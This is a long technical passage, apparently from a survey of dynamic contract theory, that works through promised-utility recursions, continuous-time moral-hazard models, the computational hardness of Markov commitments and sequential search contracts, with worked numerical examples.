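The jump in V₂ complicates computation, and it also lets the principal gain by randomizing. Suppose the agent in the running example has an outside option worth 0.15 over both steps. The plan above gives it only 0.1. The principal could add 0.05 in cash and keep 1.006, but it does better by offering the second bonus with probability 1/2 after a failure. The agent then expects 0.05 after a failure, so the first bonus must rise from 0.9 to 0.95. The agent gets 0.15 in total, and the principal keeps 1.028.

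Christopher Phelan and Robert Townsend built such lotteries into a general method in 1991. They restrict actions, payments and promises to finite lists. The unknowns are the probabilities Π(a, o, b, w′) that the contract recommends action *a*, outcome *o* occurs, the principal pays *b* and it then promises w′. The principal's profit is

> Σ Π(a, o, b, w′) [r(o) − b + γ V(w′)],

where the sum runs over all combinations. This is linear in the unknowns. The promise-keeping and incentive constraints are linear too, as is the requirement that outcomes occur with the odds that the action implies. The principal's problem for each promise *w* is therefore a linear program, although choosing an action and its payments directly would involve products of unknowns. The method starts with a guess for V, solves one program for each promise on the list, and uses the resulting profits as the next guess until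 they stop changing.

The drawback of this method is that the programs are large. With two actions, two outcomes, 100 possible payments and 100 possible promises, each program has 40,000 unknowns. Sannikov calls the method flexible but far more demanding than solving the differential equation of the continuous-time model.

Marcet and Marimon (2019), in *Recursive Contracts*, summarise the past differently. They study problems in which constraints on today's choice depend on what will happen later, as every incentive constraint in a long contract does. The best plan then violates the ordinary Bellman equation, because a principal that optimises afresh tomorrow ignores the reasons it had for today's promises. Marcet and Marimon give each such constraint a multiplier, which measures how much the principal would gain if the constraint were slightly looser. They sum the multipliers over time to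 get a weight μ on the agent's future gain. Each step then involves maximising the principal's payoff plus μ times the agent's over the principal's choices, while minimising the same expression over the new multipliers. The resulting saddle-point equation replaces the Bellman equation.

In the running example, let λ be the multiplier on the first-step incentive constraint. A unit of gain for the agent after outcome *o* then has weight λ [1 − p(o | shirk)/p(o | effort)], which is 8λ/9 after a success and −8λ after a failure. A unit of money costs the principal 1, so a moderate bonus can be optimal only if the weight after a success is also 1. This gives λ = 9/8 and a weight of −9 after a failure. With that weight, a second effort after a failure is worth 0.5 − 9 × 0.1 = −0.4 to the principal and shirking is worth 0.156, so the principal lets the agent shirk.

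After a success, however, the weight of 1 leaves the promise undetermined, because V₂(w) + w equals 0.6 for every promise of at least 0.1. A principal that looked only at the weight might pay a bonus of 0.5 and promise 0.1, and the agent would shirk. The principal must also remember that the bonus and promise have to add up to 1. Cole and Kubler, in *Recursive Contracts, Lotteries, and Weakly Concave Pareto Sets*, identify the general difficulty. The weight corresponds to the slope of the frontier between the two parties' payoffs, and where the frontier is a straight line, one slope fits many promises. They use lotteries to extend the method to such cases. *Recursive contracts in non-convex environments* (2025) also uses lotteries over actions, and carries a promised value from one period to the next alongside the accumulated multipliers to determine the choice that the multipliers leave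 open.

### When long contracts become simple

Many real contracts pay the same commission on every sale, and few look like the solution of a saddle-point equation. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1987), in *Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives*, give conditions under which a constant commission is optimal. The agent's utility is −exp(−ηx), where *x* is its total pay minus the monetary cost of its effort, and η measures its aversion to risk. All pay comes at the end. An agent with this utility takes the same gambles whether it is rich or poor, so past results do not change how it responds to a bonus. The principal therefore faces the same problem at every step and offers the same bonuses. Total pay then depends only on how often each kind of event occurred, not on the order.

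In the continuous-time version of the model, the agent controls the average rate at which output grows, while small random shocks constantly push output up and down. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the principal can then treat the whole task as a single step with normally distributed output, and consider only linear contracts. Suppose effort *a* costs ka²/2, output has variance σ², and the agent receives a share *s* of it. The agent chooses a = s/k. The combined gain, after subtracting the agent's cost of bearing risk, is s/k − s²/(2k) − ηs²σ²/2, and it is greatest when

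> s = 1 / (1 + ηkσ²).

The agent thus gets a smaller share when it is more risk-averse or when luck plays a larger part. If η, k and σ² are all 1, its share is one half.

Part of the explanation is that the agent could exploit a more complicated scheme. Under a bonus for reaching an annual target, for example, an agent that passes the target in October can stop working until January, and so can one that has fallen too far behind to catch up. A constant commission rewards further effort in both cases. But the result assumes no limit on the agent's losses. Under a linear contract, the agent must sometimes pay the principal, which limited liability forbids.

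Drew Fudenberg, Holmström and Milgrom asked in 1990 when a series of short contracts can do as well as one long contract. They found that it can if four conditions hold. The parties must be able to base contracts on all their shared information, the agent must be able to save and borrow on the same terms as the principal, each party must know the other's preferences and opportunities whenever they negotiate a new contract, and raising the agent's promised utility must always make the principal worse off.

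In the square-root example, instead of postponing half of the reward for a first success, the principal can pay it all at once and check that the agent saves the right amount. The next contract then needs to account for the agent's bank balance but not the first result. If the principal cannot see the balance, the agent can plan to shirk and save more in preparation. *Dynamic Moral Hazard* adds that an agent that has saved little because it plans to work will strictly prefer to work. The parties can then renegotiate towards a safer contract, unless the agent has the exponential utility of Holmstrom and Milgrom.

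The running example does not meet the last of the four conditions, because after a failure both parties want to raise the promise from 0 to 0.1. A series of short contracts therefore earns the principal only 1.0.

### Promised utility in continuous time

Sannikov combined promised utility with Holmström and Milgrom's continuous flow of output, but let the agent consume its pay along the way and become harder to motivate as it grows richer. Output changes by dX = A dt + σ dZ over a short time dt, where A is the agent's hidden effort and dZ is a random shock with mean zero. The agent receives non-negative pay C and has utility u(C) − h(A), where h is the cost of effort. Both parties discount at rate *r*, and Sannikov multiplies all payoffs by *r* so that a constant flow of 1 is worth 1 in total. The promised utility W then moves according to

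> dW = r (W − u(C) + h(A)) dt + r Y (dX − A dt).

The first part tracks what the principal owes the agent, which grows with interest, falls when the principal pays, and rises by the cost of any effort not yet compensated. The second part provides the incentive by raising the promise when output exceeds what the recommended effort would produce on average and lowering it when output falls short. The agent chooses the effort that maximises *Y* times effort minus *h*, so the principal can induce any given effort by choosing *Y*. If the agent can only work or shirk, the smallest sufficient *Y* is the cost of effort divided by the output it adds, much like the smallest bonus in the one-step example.

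Let F(W) be the principal's best profit when it owes W. It satisfies the differential equation

> r F(W) = max { r (a − c) + F′(W) r (W − u(c) + h(a)) + ½ F″(W) r² Y(a)² σ² },

where the maximum is over effort *a* and pay *c*. The terms on the right are the current profit, the change in profit as the promise drifts up or down, and the cost of exposing the agent to risk. F″ is negative, so the last term reduces profit, and by more when the principal asks for harder work.

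The relationship can end in two ways. If bad luck drives W to 0, the principal stops paying for good and the agent stops working. Nothing else is possible at that point, because an agent with any chance of future pay could make no effort and still expect more than 0. If good luck drives W up to a certain high level, the principal also lets the agent stop working, but with a constant income for life, because a rich agent is too expensive to motivate. With u(c) = √c, one more unit of utility costs the principal 2 when the agent consumes 1, and 10 when it consumes 25. The boundary conditions are therefore that F(0) = 0 and that, at the upper endpoint, F matches the profit from retiring the agent in both value and slope.

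When W is in the low range that Sannikov calls probationary, the agent works without pay, because paying the agent would push W closer to 0, where the relationship ends. Above this range, F′(W) = −1/u′(c), so pay and promises again cost the same at the margin and Rogerson's condition holds. Very different wage profiles satisfy that condition, so it does not determine the path of wages. In a simulation with square-root utility, most agents reach the upper endpoint rather than the lower one. Their incomes spread apart over time while their average effort falls.

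Other ways of ending the contract change only the boundary conditions. An agent with a good outside option quits before W reaches 0, and a principal may also be able to end the current job by hiring a replacement or promoting the agent. A better outside option makes the principal postpone more pay, so that W drifts away from the point where the agent would quit. It also makes the principal rely more on immediate rewards, because the threat of a bad future is weaker. A principal that can replace or promote the agent relies more on long-term rewards and gets higher effort and profit.

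### Delayed pay and termination under limited liability

Sannikov's agent is risk-averse, unlike the agent in most computational work. *Optimal Security Design and Dynamic Capital Structure in a Continuous-Time Agency Model* (DeMarzo and Sannikov, 2006) studies a risk-neutral agent with limited wealth who runs a risky project for investors. The agent can secretly divert cash and keeps a fraction λ of every dollar it takes. To deter this, the contract must raise the agent's promised utility by at least λ for each dollar it reports. The same equations describe an agent that can secretly reduce its effort.

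The best contract has two thresholds. While the promise W lies between them, the agent receives no pay, and each dollar of cash flow above or below the expected amount raises or lowers W by λ. When W reaches the upper threshold W₁, the principal pays the agent any amount that would otherwise push W above W₁. When W falls to R, the value of the agent's outside option, the principal ends the project, even though it is still profitable on average and the agent has done nothing wrong.

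Between the thresholds, the principal's profit b(W) solves

> r b(W) = μ + ρ W b′(W) + ½ λ² σ² b″(W),

where μ is now the expected cash flow, and *r* and ρ are the discount rates of the principal and the agent. Three boundary conditions complete the solution. At R the principal gets the liquidation value of the project. At W₁ one more unit of promise costs exactly one unit of cash, so b′(W₁) = −1. Finally, b″(W₁) = 0, which locates W₁ where r b(W₁) + ρW₁ = μ. Delaying pay keeps the promise further from R and makes termination less likely, but the agent is less patient than the principal, so delay has a cost. The principal keeps delaying until the returns that the two parties require use up the whole expected cash flow.

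DeMarzo and Sannikov show that ordinary securities can implement this contract. The agent holds a share λ of the company's equity, and the company has long-term debt and a credit line. The agent's promised utility W is R plus λ times the unused credit. Suppose R is 0, λ is one half and the credit limit is 20. When the company has drawn 12, the agent's promised utility is 4, and a further loss of 8 ends the project. The agent collects dividends only after the company has repaid the credit line. Because the credit line balance tracks W, nobody has to calculate W separately. The contract still works if the agent can save secretly, because the agent is risk-neutral and its savings earn less than its discount rate.

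Termination is a blunt penalty when steps are discrete, so the principal may have to terminate at random, as with the coin toss after a failure in the running example. In continuous time, W moves in such small amounts that randomisation is unnecessary. The principal can also shrink the project instead of ending it. In the discrete-time model of *Dynamic Security Design* (Biais, Mariotti and colleagues, 2004), the company shrinks when it runs short of cash and pays dividends once its retained earnings reach a threshold.

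None of these models with limited liability has a fixed deadline. Bovo, De Angelis and Villeneuve (2026), in *A continuous-time dynamic contracting problem with limited liability and finite horizon*, add both features to the model of Holmstrom and Milgrom. The agent is risk-averse and receives one non-negative payment at the end. The promise can therefore never fall below zero, and if it reaches zero early, the agent stops working until the contract expires. The linear rule no longer holds, and the principal starts with weaker incentives because tying pay strongly to output would make a run of bad luck more likely to exhaust the promise. As the deadline approaches, there is less time for such a run, and the incentives rise to the level Holmstrom and Milgrom found.

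This gives a new explanation for stronger incentives late in a contract, which economists usually attribute to managers who no longer worry about their reputation or who can manipulate short-term results. Bovo and colleagues also find that the principal should start by promising the agent more than its outside option, an excess they call a Golden Hello. It is a buffer against early bad luck, so it grows with the length of the contract, which would not happen if it reflected only the agent's bargaining power.

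Delay is not always best, even when the principal can commit. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) considers an entrepreneur who is willing to work but sticks with each idea for too long. The investor cannot see how the entrepreneur searches and can offer only a share of the eventual success. If both know how hard the problem is, the investor should start with a large share and reduce it over time. Early exploration is worth the most because an idea tried early raises the chance of success at every later date. If the difficulty is unknown, each failure makes both more pessimistic, and the investor may have to raise the share again to keep the search going. The best contract can then tolerate or even reward an early failure, the opposite of what the principal does in the running example.

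## Computing committed contracts: why forgetting the past makes the problem harder

Bollini and colleagues prove that the best Markov commitment is harder to compute than the best history-dependent one, even though a Markov policy takes up far less space. Their model is a task of H steps in which every cost and reward lies between 0 and 1 and no payment exceeds a cap B. At each step the principal may randomly choose a contract paired with a recommended action, and the agent sees both before it acts. Getting within a certain small percentage of the best Markov commitment is NP-hard, but a polynomial-time algorithm can get as close as the principal likes to the best history-dependent commitment.

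### A covering problem inside the contract problem

A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would also give fast algorithms for a large family of problems that researchers have spent decades trying to solve quickly without success. An algorithm is fast if its running time grows polynomially with the size of the input. Researchers usually prove that a problem is NP-hard with a reduction, which translates one of those hard problems into the new one, so that solving the new problem also solves the original.

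Bollini and colleagues start from the vertex cover problem. A graph consists of points, called vertices, and lines between pairs of them, called edges. A vertex cover is a set of vertices that contains at least one end of every edge. If the edges are roads and the vertices are junctions, guards at the junctions in a vertex cover could watch every road. Finding a smallest cover is NP-hard. Paola Alimonti and Viggo Kann showed in 2000 that estimating its size to within a certain percentage is also NP-hard, even when no vertex has more than three edges.

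The reduction turns such a graph into a task with a state for every edge and every vertex. The agent starts at a random edge with probability 9/10 and at a random vertex with probability 1/10. From an edge, it can stop at no cost, which earns the principal nothing, or move to either endpoint, which costs the agent 1/4 and is worth 1/4 to the principal.

At a vertex, the agent can work hard at a cost of 1/2 and succeed for certain, make a half-hearted effort at a cost of 1/8 and succeed half the time, or do nothing. Success is worth 1 to the principal. The smallest bonus that induces hard work is 3/4, which leaves the agent a rent of 1/4 and the principal a profit of 1/4. A bonus of 1/4 is enough to induce a half-hearted effort, and it leaves the agent no rent and the principal a profit of 3/8. The principal therefore prefers the low bonus for an agent that starts at the vertex.

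For an agent that starts at an edge, the high bonus is better, because the rent of 1/4 exactly covers the cost of the move. If the principal offers the high bonus at one or both ends of the edge, the agent moves there without further pay, and the principal earns 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2. If it offers the low bonus at both ends, it must pay for the move separately and earns at most 3/8.

A high bonus therefore costs the principal 1/8 whenever the agent starts at that vertex, and an edge with no high bonus at either end costs it 1/8 whenever the agent starts at that edge. The agent starts at an edge nine times as often as at a vertex, and the graph has at most three edges for every two vertices. It always pays to add a high bonus for the sake of a single uncovered edge. The best Markov commitment thus offers the high bonus at the vertices of a smallest cover and the low bonus elsewhere. If that cover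 contains *k* of the *n* vertices, the principal earns

> 9/10 × 1/2 + 1/10 × [k/n × 1/4 + (1 − k/n) × 3/8] = 39/80 − k/(80n).

Anyone who could compute this profit could determine *k* from it. A sufficiently good approximation of the profit would also give a good approximation of *k*, because a smallest cover contains at least a sixth of the vertices that have edges.

The theorem only concerns high precision, however. In these tasks, a principal that offers the high bonus at every vertex earns 38/80, at most 3% less than the best Markov commitment earns. So the proof does not rule out a fast method that always earns, say, 90% of the best commitment's payoff.

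### Why a larger choice of policies is easier to search

A history-dependent policy avoids the covering problem. It offers 3/4 to an agent that arrived from an edge and 1/4 to an agent that started at the vertex, and it earns 39/80 on any graph. The problem is also easy for a principal without commitment, which offers the low bonus at every vertex, pays 1/4 for each move, and earns 3/8.

The Markov problem is hard because the same contract must apply to agents that arrived by different routes. The bonus at a vertex affects up to three edges, and each edge is also affected by the bonus at its other end, so the choices depend on one another across the whole graph. If the contract can depend on the route, the principal can choose what follows each route separately. Linear programs similarly go from easy to generally hard when the unknowns can no longer be fractions and must be whole numbers,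 even though this leaves far fewer values to choose from.

The number of histories still grows exponentially with the number of steps, so the principal may be unable to write down a history-dependent policy. But it is enough to be able to compute the right action for any given history, as *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2026) argues for a related planning problem.

### Policies that store a promise

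Bollini and colleagues do this with promised utility, a single number that economists use to summarize a history. In a promise-form policy, the principal's choices depend only on the time step, the state *s* and the current promise *w*. The principal recommends action *a* with probability φₐ and offers the contract bₐ with it. If the next state is s′, the new promise is w′ₐ(s′). The principal can find the current promise after any history by starting from the initial promise and replaying the recorded states, contracts and recommendations one step at a time. Some policy of this form earns the principal as much as the best history-dependent policy.

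The idea had already worked in a related problem, studied in *Persuading Farsighted Receivers in MDPs* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2023), where a sender steers a receiver by choosing what information to disclose. Bollini and colleagues describe a promise in that setting as a minimum, and the receiver may end up with much more. For the contract problem, where the principal cannot see the agent's action, they define a promise more strictly, as the exact amount that the agent expects.

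The principal must then keep its promises, at least approximately. A policy is η-honest if, for every state and every promise in use,

> | Σₐ φₐ { Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) [bₐ(s′) + w′ₐ(s′)] − c(s, a) } − w | ≤ η.

The braces contain the agent's expected gain from following recommendation *a*, which is the payment plus the new promise, minus the cost. Its average over all recommendations must be within η of *w*. When η = 0, this is the promise-keeping constraint of Spear and Srivastava for a risk-neutral agent without discounting. The errors can add up over time, so with ten steps left, the agent's true expected gain may differ from the promise by up to 10η.

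The incentive constraint has the same form as in Spear and Srivastava's recursion, but it must hold separately for each recommended action. For any given next state, the payment and the new promise are the same whether the agent complies or deviates, because the principal cannot tell which happened. A deviation changes only the agent's cost and the probability of reaching each next state.

This constraint is local, covering only a single step and the promises for the next one, but it also deters an agent that plans to deviate several times. If the policy is exactly honest, the agent gains nothing by deviating at the last step. One step earlier, it therefore cannot do better than to deviate once and then comply, and the constraint makes that unprofitable too. The same argument applies to each earlier step, so the agent has no profitable deviation of any length. If the policy is η-honest, Bollini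 and colleagues show that the agent can gain at most 2ηH² by deviating. For ten steps and η = 0.001, this bound is 0.2.

### Filling the table backwards

A promise could be any number from 0 to HB, so the algorithm restricts promises to a grid with spacing δ. It then fills a table, beginning with the last step. The entry for a state and a promise holds the most that the principal can earn from that state onward while keeping the promise, or −∞ if it cannot keep it. Here are some of the entries for the running example performed twice, with a grid spacing of 0.05 and exactly kept promises:

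| Promise to the agent | Principal's profit from the last step | Principal's profit from both steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.156 | 0.311 |
| 0.05 | 0.328 | 0.683 |
| 0.10 | 0.500 | 1.056 |
| 0.15 | 0.450 | 1.028 |
| 0.20 | 0.400 | 1.000 |

To keep a promise of 0.05 at the last step, the principal offers a bonus of 1 with probability 1/2 and nothing otherwise, so its profit is halfway between the entries above and below. At the start, the principal picks the promise with the largest entry, which is 0.10. The policy stored with that entry is the committed plan from the earlier sections. The algorithm finds this plan without listing histories.

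To compute one entry, the principal has to choose the odds of each recommendation, the contract that goes with it, and the new promise for each possible next state. The direct formulation is slow to solve because it multiplies unknown odds by unknown payments and restricts the promises to the grid. To make it a linear program, Bollini and colleagues treat each product of odds and payment as a single unknown, much as Phelan and Townsend did with their lotteries. They also allow lotteries over the new promise, so its average can fall between two grid points.

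After solving the program, the algorithm replaces each average with whichever neighbouring grid point is more profitable for the principal. This does not reduce the principal's profit, because the table is concave, meaning that the increase in profit from one promise to the next never gets larger. At least one of the two neighbours is then as profitable as the lottery.

The linear program also allows an error of δ in each promise, and the rounding adds another δ, so the policy is 2δ-honest. The bound above therefore limits the agent's gain from deviating to at most 4δH². For any ε, setting the spacing δ to ε/(4H²) makes the policy incentive compatible to within ε. If the agent follows the recommendations, the principal earns at least as much as under the best exactly incentive-compatible policy. The running time is polynomial in the size of the task and in 1/ε.

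The proof has a small gap at the rounding step because it ignores the effect of rounding on the local constraint. Moving a promise by up to δ can shift the comparison between two actions by up to 2δ. The principal can avoid this by drawing the new promise from the lottery instead of rounding it, which preserves the average exactly. A slightly finer grid would also work. The *Matteo Bollini* page of the bibliographic site csauthors.net lists the paper only as a 2024 preprint, with no conference or journal version that might have corrected the step.

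### Repairing an approximate plan

An agent may deviate for even a small gain, and the deviation can cause the principal a large loss. In a single step of the running example, a bonus of 0.95 makes effort approximately incentive compatible for ε = 0.04. The principal would earn 0.545 if the agent made the effort. But the agent gains 0.04 by shirking, so it shirks, and the principal earns only 0.061, a loss of 0.484.

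Bollini and colleagues repair such plans by giving the agent a small stake in the result. They replace each payment *p* with

> p′ = (1 − √ε) p + √ε r,

where *r* is the principal's reward for the same outcome. In the example √ε is 0.2, so the bonus becomes 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 14/9 = 1.071. Effort now brings the agent 0.164 and shirking 0.107, so it works. The principal earns 0.436, which is 20% less than the 0.545 it had hoped for.

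Raising the bonus to 1 would have cost the principal less here and left it with 0.5. In a long task with many actions, though, it is not obvious which payments to raise, and raising one can disturb the incentives at earlier steps. The repair avoids that choice by using the same formula everywhere.

It works because of what it does to the agent's total gain. The new payment equals the old payment plus √ε times (r − p), and r − p is what the principal would have kept under the old contract. Whatever the agent does, over however many steps,

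> agent's new gain = agent's old gain + √ε × principal's old profit.

Suppose the agent still deviates from the original plan, and the deviation would have reduced the principal's old profit by D. The agent loses √ε × D through its stake and gains at most ε, because the old plan was incentive compatible to within ε. It will therefore deviate only if √ε × D ≤ ε, that is, if D is at most √ε.

The repair leaves some harmless deviations in place. If success is worth 1.1 instead of 14/9, the principal would earn 0.135 from effort and 0.015 from shirking under the old contract, which has a bonus of 0.95. The difference of 0.12 is less than √ε = 0.2, so the theory does not guarantee that the repair will induce effort. In this case it does not, because the new bonus of 0.98 gives the agent 0.082 from effort and 0.098 from shirking.

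The repair reduces the principal's profit in two ways. Deviations the agent still makes reduce it by at most √ε, and the agent's stake is a fraction √ε of a profit that cannot exceed H. Together the loss is at most (H+1)√ε. A larger stake would deter more deviations but give away more of the profit. For long tasks, a stake of √(ε/H) balances these two losses better, and the same argument shows that the total is at most 2√(εH). Over 100 steps, the bound is 20√ε instead of 101√ε.

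Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen used this kind of repair for a single step in 2021. The multi-step version applies to any approximately incentive-compatible policy, not just one from the table. Since the rewards are non-negative, the new payments are too, so the repair respects limited liability.

Once the contracts have changed, the old recommendations and promises may be wrong. The algorithm works backwards through the steps again, finds the agent's best action under each new contract, and recommends that action. It then replaces every promise with what the agent will now get. If two promises in the same state become equal, the algorithm keeps the continuation that earns the principal more, so the policy does not grow. The bound on the loss holds however the agent chooses between equally good actions, whereas the exact optimum usually relies on an indifferent agent doing what the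 principal prefers.

### What the algorithm requires

A polynomial-time algorithm can still be impractical. Suppose a task has ten steps, payments cannot exceed 1, and the principal wants to come within 0.1 of the best possible profit. Setting (H+1)√ε = 0.1 gives an ε of about 0.00008 and a spacing δ of about 0.0000002. The grid then has about 48 million promises, and the algorithm must solve a linear program for each of them in every state and every step. The smaller stake of √(ε/H) reduces the number to 16 million. These figures come from a worst-case guarantee, so a much coarser grid may often be enough, as it is in the running example. Bollini and colleagues report no experiments that would show how coarse the grid can be.

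The method also needs a last step to start from. *Value-Set Iteration* (2025) treats tasks without one in a related setting, where several players receive recommendations that none of them can gain by ignoring. For each state, its algorithm repeatedly refines an estimate of the set of payoff combinations that the players could be promised, but the estimate converges to the true set only in the limit. For contracts with discounting, the principal could presumably end the table at a distant step and let the repair handle the omitted later payoffs as one more small error.

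Throughout, the principal must know the agent's costs and the probability of every transition. If the costs are slightly wrong, the computed policy may still be approximately incentive compatible, in which case the stake limits the damage. There is no such protection when the errors are large. Gan and colleagues study a model that adds private information on both sides and replaces the single promise with a set of achievable values. They also give an algorithm that starts without knowing the transition probabilities. Over T repetitions of the task, its regret grows roughly as T^(2/3), so the average shortfall per repetition tends to zero.

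The agent has to plan perfectly over all the remaining steps. In the running example, an agent that ignores the second step will shirk when the first bonus is 0.9, because its immediate payoff is only 0.01 from effort and 0.09 from shirking. The principal's expected payoff is then 0.256 instead of 1.056.

Small mistakes are less of a problem after the repair. If the agent's behaviour falls short of its best response by at most ε′ over the whole task, the argument about the stake still applies, and the principal loses at most (ε + ε′)/√ε in old profit, so a principal that expects mistakes can choose a larger stake. For a single step, Bacchiocchi, Gan and colleagues (2025) go further in *Contract Design Under Approximate Best Responses* and compute the optimal contract for an agent that may take any action close enough to its best. Their algorithm runs in polynomial time, which they call perhaps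 surprising because the corresponding problem in general Stackelberg games is intractable.

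## One payment at the end of many steps

The timing of a payment matters less than the information it depends on. In the two-step running example, the principal could hold back both bonuses until the end, paying 1.9 after two successes, 0.9 after a success followed by a failure, and nothing if the first attempt failed. Neither party discounts, so the agent would work as before and the principal would still earn 1.056. The problem changes when the principal sees only a final result and the agent decides how many steps to take.

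*Sequential Contracts* (Ezra, Feldman and Schlesinger, 2024) studies contracts in which the principal pays once, after the agent has finished acting. One of its examples is a recruiter who interviews several candidates and proposes one. In the model, the agent has *n* possible actions, each with a cost and a random outcome. It takes them one at a time, sees each outcome before deciding whether to continue, and finally chooses one outcome to submit. The principal sees only that outcome, *o*, and pays b(o). The agent bears the cost of every action it took, including those whose outcomes it did not submit.

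### When the agent stops

Once the contract is fixed, the agent faces what economists call Pandora's box problem, which Martin Weitzman solved in the 1970s for independent outcomes. Each action *a* has a reservation value *z*, defined by

> Σₒ p(o | a) max(b(o) − z, 0) = c(a).

An agent that already holds a result paying *z*, the reservation value of action *a*, is indifferent between stopping and trying *a* once more. Its best strategy is to take the actions in decreasing order of *z* and stop when the best payment it holds exceeds the next action's *z*.

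Suppose a data scientist can build a model for a client in two ways. A good model is worth 10 to the client and a mediocre one 4. Method A costs the scientist 1 and produces a good model with probability 1/4 and a mediocre one otherwise. Method B costs 2 and produces a good model half the time and nothing otherwise. The best plan for the two parties together is to start with A and try B if the first model is mediocre. On average, this plan produces a model worth 7.75 and costs 2.5, which leaves 5.25 to divide.

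If the client pays a fixed share of the model's value, the scientist starts work at a share of 2/11 but uses only method A. The scientist is already paid for a mediocre model, so getting a good one from method B would add only its share of the 6 difference in value. Method B costs 2 and succeeds half the time, so the scientist carries on to it only if its share is at least 2/3. The client would keep only 2.58 at that share, compared with 4.5 at 2/11, so it does better with the lower share.

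A payment of 4 for a good model and nothing for a mediocre one works much better. Both reservation values are then 0, so the scientist is just willing to try A and, if necessary, B. The client keeps the whole 5.25. The contract works because the scientist loses nothing by continuing to search.

*Robust Contracting for Sequential Search* (Durandard, Vaidya and Xu, 2025) derives the same kind of contract from different assumptions. The principal knows only one of the agent's possible projects and wants the best worst-case result. Every optimal contract then resembles debt, because the agent earns nothing unless the result exceeds a threshold. In the example, the client keeps the first 6 of the model's value and the scientist gets the rest. Carroll's similar worst-case reasoning for a single step led instead to a contract that pays the agent a fixed share of the result.

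### Computing the best contract

The best fixed share is easy to compute. As the share rises, the agent changes its strategy only when two reservation values cross or when one of them crosses the payment for some outcome. Ezra and colleagues show that with *m* outcomes the strategy changes at most on the order of n²m times. Between two such changes, a higher share makes the principal pay more without changing what the agent does, so the principal only has to check the shares where the strategy changes. In the example, these are 2/11 and 2/3.

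A general contract has *m* payments, so the switching points become surfaces in *m*-dimensional space. The best contract lies at a corner where several surfaces meet. If the number of outcomes is fixed, the number of corners grows only polynomially with the number of actions, and Ezra and colleagues can check them all. They leave open whether a fast method exists when there are many outcomes.

A principal may lose a lot by using a fixed share. Ezra and colleagues construct cases with three outcomes in which the best contract earns more than the best share by a factor that grows in proportion to *n*. Two of the outcomes are equally valuable successes, so a fixed share must reward them equally. But the probability of one of them exactly equals the cost of the action. By paying the full value of 1 for that outcome, the principal exactly covers the agent's cost and keeps almost all the value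 of the other.

These methods need independent outcomes. When outcomes are correlated, for instance because the same flaw in the data makes several actions fail, even getting within a fixed factor of the best contract is NP-hard, although the task can only succeed or fail. The proof uses a group of low-cost actions for which it is NP-hard to tell whether at least one succeeds in every possible circumstance. If so, a share of 3/4 induces the agent to try them until one succeeds, and the principal keeps 1/4. If not, the agent works only for a share close to 1, and the principal keeps almost nothing.

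### When the principal knows which action succeeded

In *Designing Exploration Contracts* (Hoefer, Schecker and Schewior, 2024), the payment can depend on which action produced the result. A house buyer, for example, knows which house the estate agent chose but not which others the estate agent inspected. If the agent cares only about its pay and costs, the principal can then earn as much as it would by doing the search itself at the same cost.

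To find the contract, the principal computes a reservation value φ(a) for each action, using its own values r(o) in place of the payments. It then pays max(r(o) − φ(a), 0) for outcome *o* of action *a*. The expected payment for each action equals its cost, so the agent earns no rent and is willing to search in the order the principal prefers. The agent stops at the first outcome that earns it a payment, which is also when the principal would stop.

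In the data scientist's case, φ is 6 for both methods, which gives the contract above. Suppose method B costs 2.5 instead of 2. The client should then pay 4 for a good model from A and 5 for one from B, and it keeps 4.875. If the client cannot tell which method the scientist used, it must pay 5 for a good model from either and keeps 4.625, which is 0.25 less.

The problem is harder if the agent has its own interest in the result. Suppose an estate agent can inspect two houses at a cost of 1 each, and each is sound with probability 1/2. If sound, the first house is worth 6 to the buyer and earns the estate agent a commission of 5 from the seller, while the second is worth 12 to the buyer but earns a commission of only 3. An unsound house is worth nothing to either. Without a payment from the buyer, the estate agent starts with the first house, and the buyer's expected gain is 6. If the buyer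 offers a payment of 2 for choosing the second house, that house's reservation value for the estate agent rises from 1 to 3, the same as the first house's. The estate agent is then willing to start with the second house, and the buyer's expected gain, after the payment, is 6.5.

Hoefer and colleagues compute the best contract quickly when, as here, only one possible result of each action has any value. They also solve the case where the actions are identical and the principal values only one result. In that case, the best contract may offer different payments for the same result from two identical actions, so that the agent searches in two phases. They leave the general case open.

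### Handing in several results

*Sequential Linear Contracts on Matroids* (Pashkovich, Skitsko and Xing, 2026) extends the model of Ezra and colleagues to an agent that hands in several results and receives a share of their total value. In its example, an investment firm's agent researches investments at a cost and must choose a diversified set. The permitted sets form a matroid, a structure in which adding the most valuable permitted item at each turn always leads to the best set. For example, the sets of at most five investments form a matroid, even if no more than two may come from the same industry. The sets of links in a network that contain no closed loop also form a matroid.

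The agent's best strategy is still a simple rule based on reservation values, and the principal still has only polynomially many shares to check. It is hard to compute what the principal earns at a given share, because that depends on how often the agent reaches a costly investment without skipping it. The agent skips an investment that would add nothing to those it has already chosen. In the network case, the probability that it does not skip is the probability that two given points are disconnected when each link works with a known probability.

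Pashkovich and colleagues prove that finding the best share is essentially equivalent to computing this probability. To show that the contract problem is at least as hard, they choose costs and values so that the best share is either 0 or close to 1. The principal earns a known amount β with a share of 0, and almost exactly the unknown probability with a share close to 1. Checking which share is better for different values of β therefore narrows the range in which the probability can lie.

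The best share is therefore easy to find under a simple limit or nested limits, such as the cap per industry. For networks, finding it is #P-hard, or at least as hard as counting the solutions of any NP problem. Simulation still gives a good approximation if the expected values of the investments do not differ too widely.

### A look halfway

In *The Power of Information for Intermediate States in Contract Design*, Zhang and Fang (2026) study what a principal gains from observing an intermediate state of a task. The agent's initial action leads, with some probability, to an intermediate state, where its final action produces the outcome. The principal sees the state and the outcome but neither action, and values only the outcome. A standard contract pays only for the outcome. The principal can improve on it by adding a bonus for reaching certain states, or by ending the task in certain states,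 in which case neither party receives anything.

In one of their examples, a teacher gains 5 if a student's program works. Early effort costs the student 1.8 and gives a 0.9 chance of passing a mid-term presentation. Without that effort, the student fails it. After a pass, the program always works. After a fail, it works with probability 0.1, or 0.8 if the student makes a further effort that costs 2. The best standard contract pays the student 20/9 if the program works, and the teacher earns 2.53 on average.

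Zhang and Fang's alternative pays 2 for a pass and 0.1 for a working program, which raises the teacher's profit to 2.659. Dropping the 0.1 raises the profit further, to 2.75, and the bonus of 2 alone just covers the early effort. If the teacher instead ends the task after a fail and pays 2 for a working program, the profit is slightly lower, at 2.70, because the teacher forgoes the occasional lucky success.

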